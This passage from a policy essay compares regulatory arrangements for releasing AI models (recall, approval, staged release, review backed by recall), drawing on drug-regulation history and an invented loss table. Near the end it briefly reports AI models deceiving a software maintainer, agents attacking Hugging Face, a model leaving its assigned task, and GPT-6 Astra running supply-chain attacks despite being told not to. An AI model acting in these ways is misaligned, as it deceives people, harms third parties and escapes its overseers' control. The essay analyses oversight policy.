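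Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that the thalidomide disaster had made companies and doctors more cautious in every country. They also noted that a simple count gives a minor variation the same weight as an important new treatment. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had access to the same science but regulated drugs less strictly. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline.

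Thalidomide also shows why average losses can be a poor guide. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, even under the older, weaker law. One success of this kind can outweigh many delays. The case also shows that a review with a deadline can work if officials can pause the deadline when they lack information. The executive order does not let them pause its thirty-day period.

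Drug trials take years, while the known waits for AI models have taken days or weeks, so Peltzman's numbers are less relevant to a 13-day preview than to what a review might become. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* argues that the FDA sent more and more devices through its strictest process over 20 years, which made reviews longer and harder to predict. The institute campaigns against regulation, so its account is one-sided, but officials plausibly do have an incentive to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product and seldom notices when they delay a useful one.

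### Four arrangements compared

A government could rely on recall alone, approval alone, staged release with monitoring, or review backed by the power to recall a model. We can compare these options using an invented example in which, as before, one model in ten has a serious fault, and a review takes 13 days and catches half of these faults.

In a staged release, selected partners use the model for 13 days. Their use produces a quarter of the model's normal benefit, so the public loses the equivalent of 9.75 days of full benefit. Monitoring reveals a quarter of the faults before general release, and the partners do no harm with those faults. If monitoring reveals a fault later, the developer itself withdraws the model.

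The table gives the average loss per launch, in days of benefit, for three kinds of fault. In the first two columns, the fault does harm equal to ten days of benefit for each day the model stays on sale. Finding the fault and withdrawing the model takes 40 days in the first column (20 with monitoring) and three days in the second. Under approval alone, nobody can withdraw the model, so the harm continues for 120 days, until open-weight models catch up. In the last column, all the harm, equal to 1,000 days of benefit, occurs on the first day of general release.

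| Arrangement | Gradual harm, found slowly | Gradual harm, found in three days | Immediate and irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 40 | 3 | 100 |
| Approval only | 73 | 73 | 63 |
| Staged release with monitoring | 25 | 12 | 85 |
| Review backed by recall | 33 | 15 | 63 |

Recall alone is the best arrangement when people find faults quickly and the harm builds up slowly, but the worst when the harm is immediate, because the recall order always comes too late to prevent it. Many software faults are found quickly and cause harm slowly, so reviewing every update to every model would be wasteful.

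Approval alone does badly in the first two columns because officials can do nothing about a fault they missed. Few governments would choose it. The FDA, for example, can act against a device after approving it, and China's internet regulator still polices chatbots after their filing is complete. Customers may also wrongly assume that an approved model has no serious faults.

Staged release with monitoring works best when harm is gradual and hard to notice. It also provides evidence from real work, which simulations cannot fully replace. But careful partners may never try what a criminal would try on the first day. Access can also be stolen, as in the reported breach of Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

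A review backed by recall works as well as approval alone against immediate harm, and much better when a fault does its damage slowly. Officials could improve it by reviewing the model during the partner stage and keeping the monitoring afterwards. The three losses would then be about 20, 11 and 60 days, and the first and last of these are lower than under any single arrangement. This is close to how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, although the approval of individual customers added a restriction that the example does not need.

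The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one model in fifty has a serious fault and reviewers catch a fifth of those faults, the average loss is 20 days with recall alone, even when the harm is immediate, and 29 days with a 13-day review backed by recall. Officials who want the public to accept the wait therefore need some evidence that they find faults developers miss. For a model no more capable than those already on sale, the chance of a new and serious danger is probably low enough to release it without review.

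A recall can itself do harm if officials order it for a minor fault, as they may have done with Fable 5. Published criteria would reduce this risk by stating beforehand which faults justify a recall, who must show that a fault exists and how a developer can contest the decision. They would also ease the problem Kolstad and colleagues describe, because a company that knows the standard has less reason to take too little care or too much.

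Anthropic's scale for the severity of jailbreaks could supply part of such a standard, because it measures what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. But it covers only what a person can make a model do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no jailbreak, and neither did Mythos 5 when it deceived a software maintainer. The standard would also have to cover a model that leaves its assigned task without anyone telling it to, and apply while the developer is still testing the model.

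A fixed list of criteria could make officials slow to act on a danger that is not on it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), UK AISI built its supply-chain test only after real attacks showed its staff what to look for, and the institute warns that testers must also spot failures no earlier model has shown. One solution would be to let officials suspend a model for a few days over an unlisted danger, provided they then give written reasons and a court can review them.
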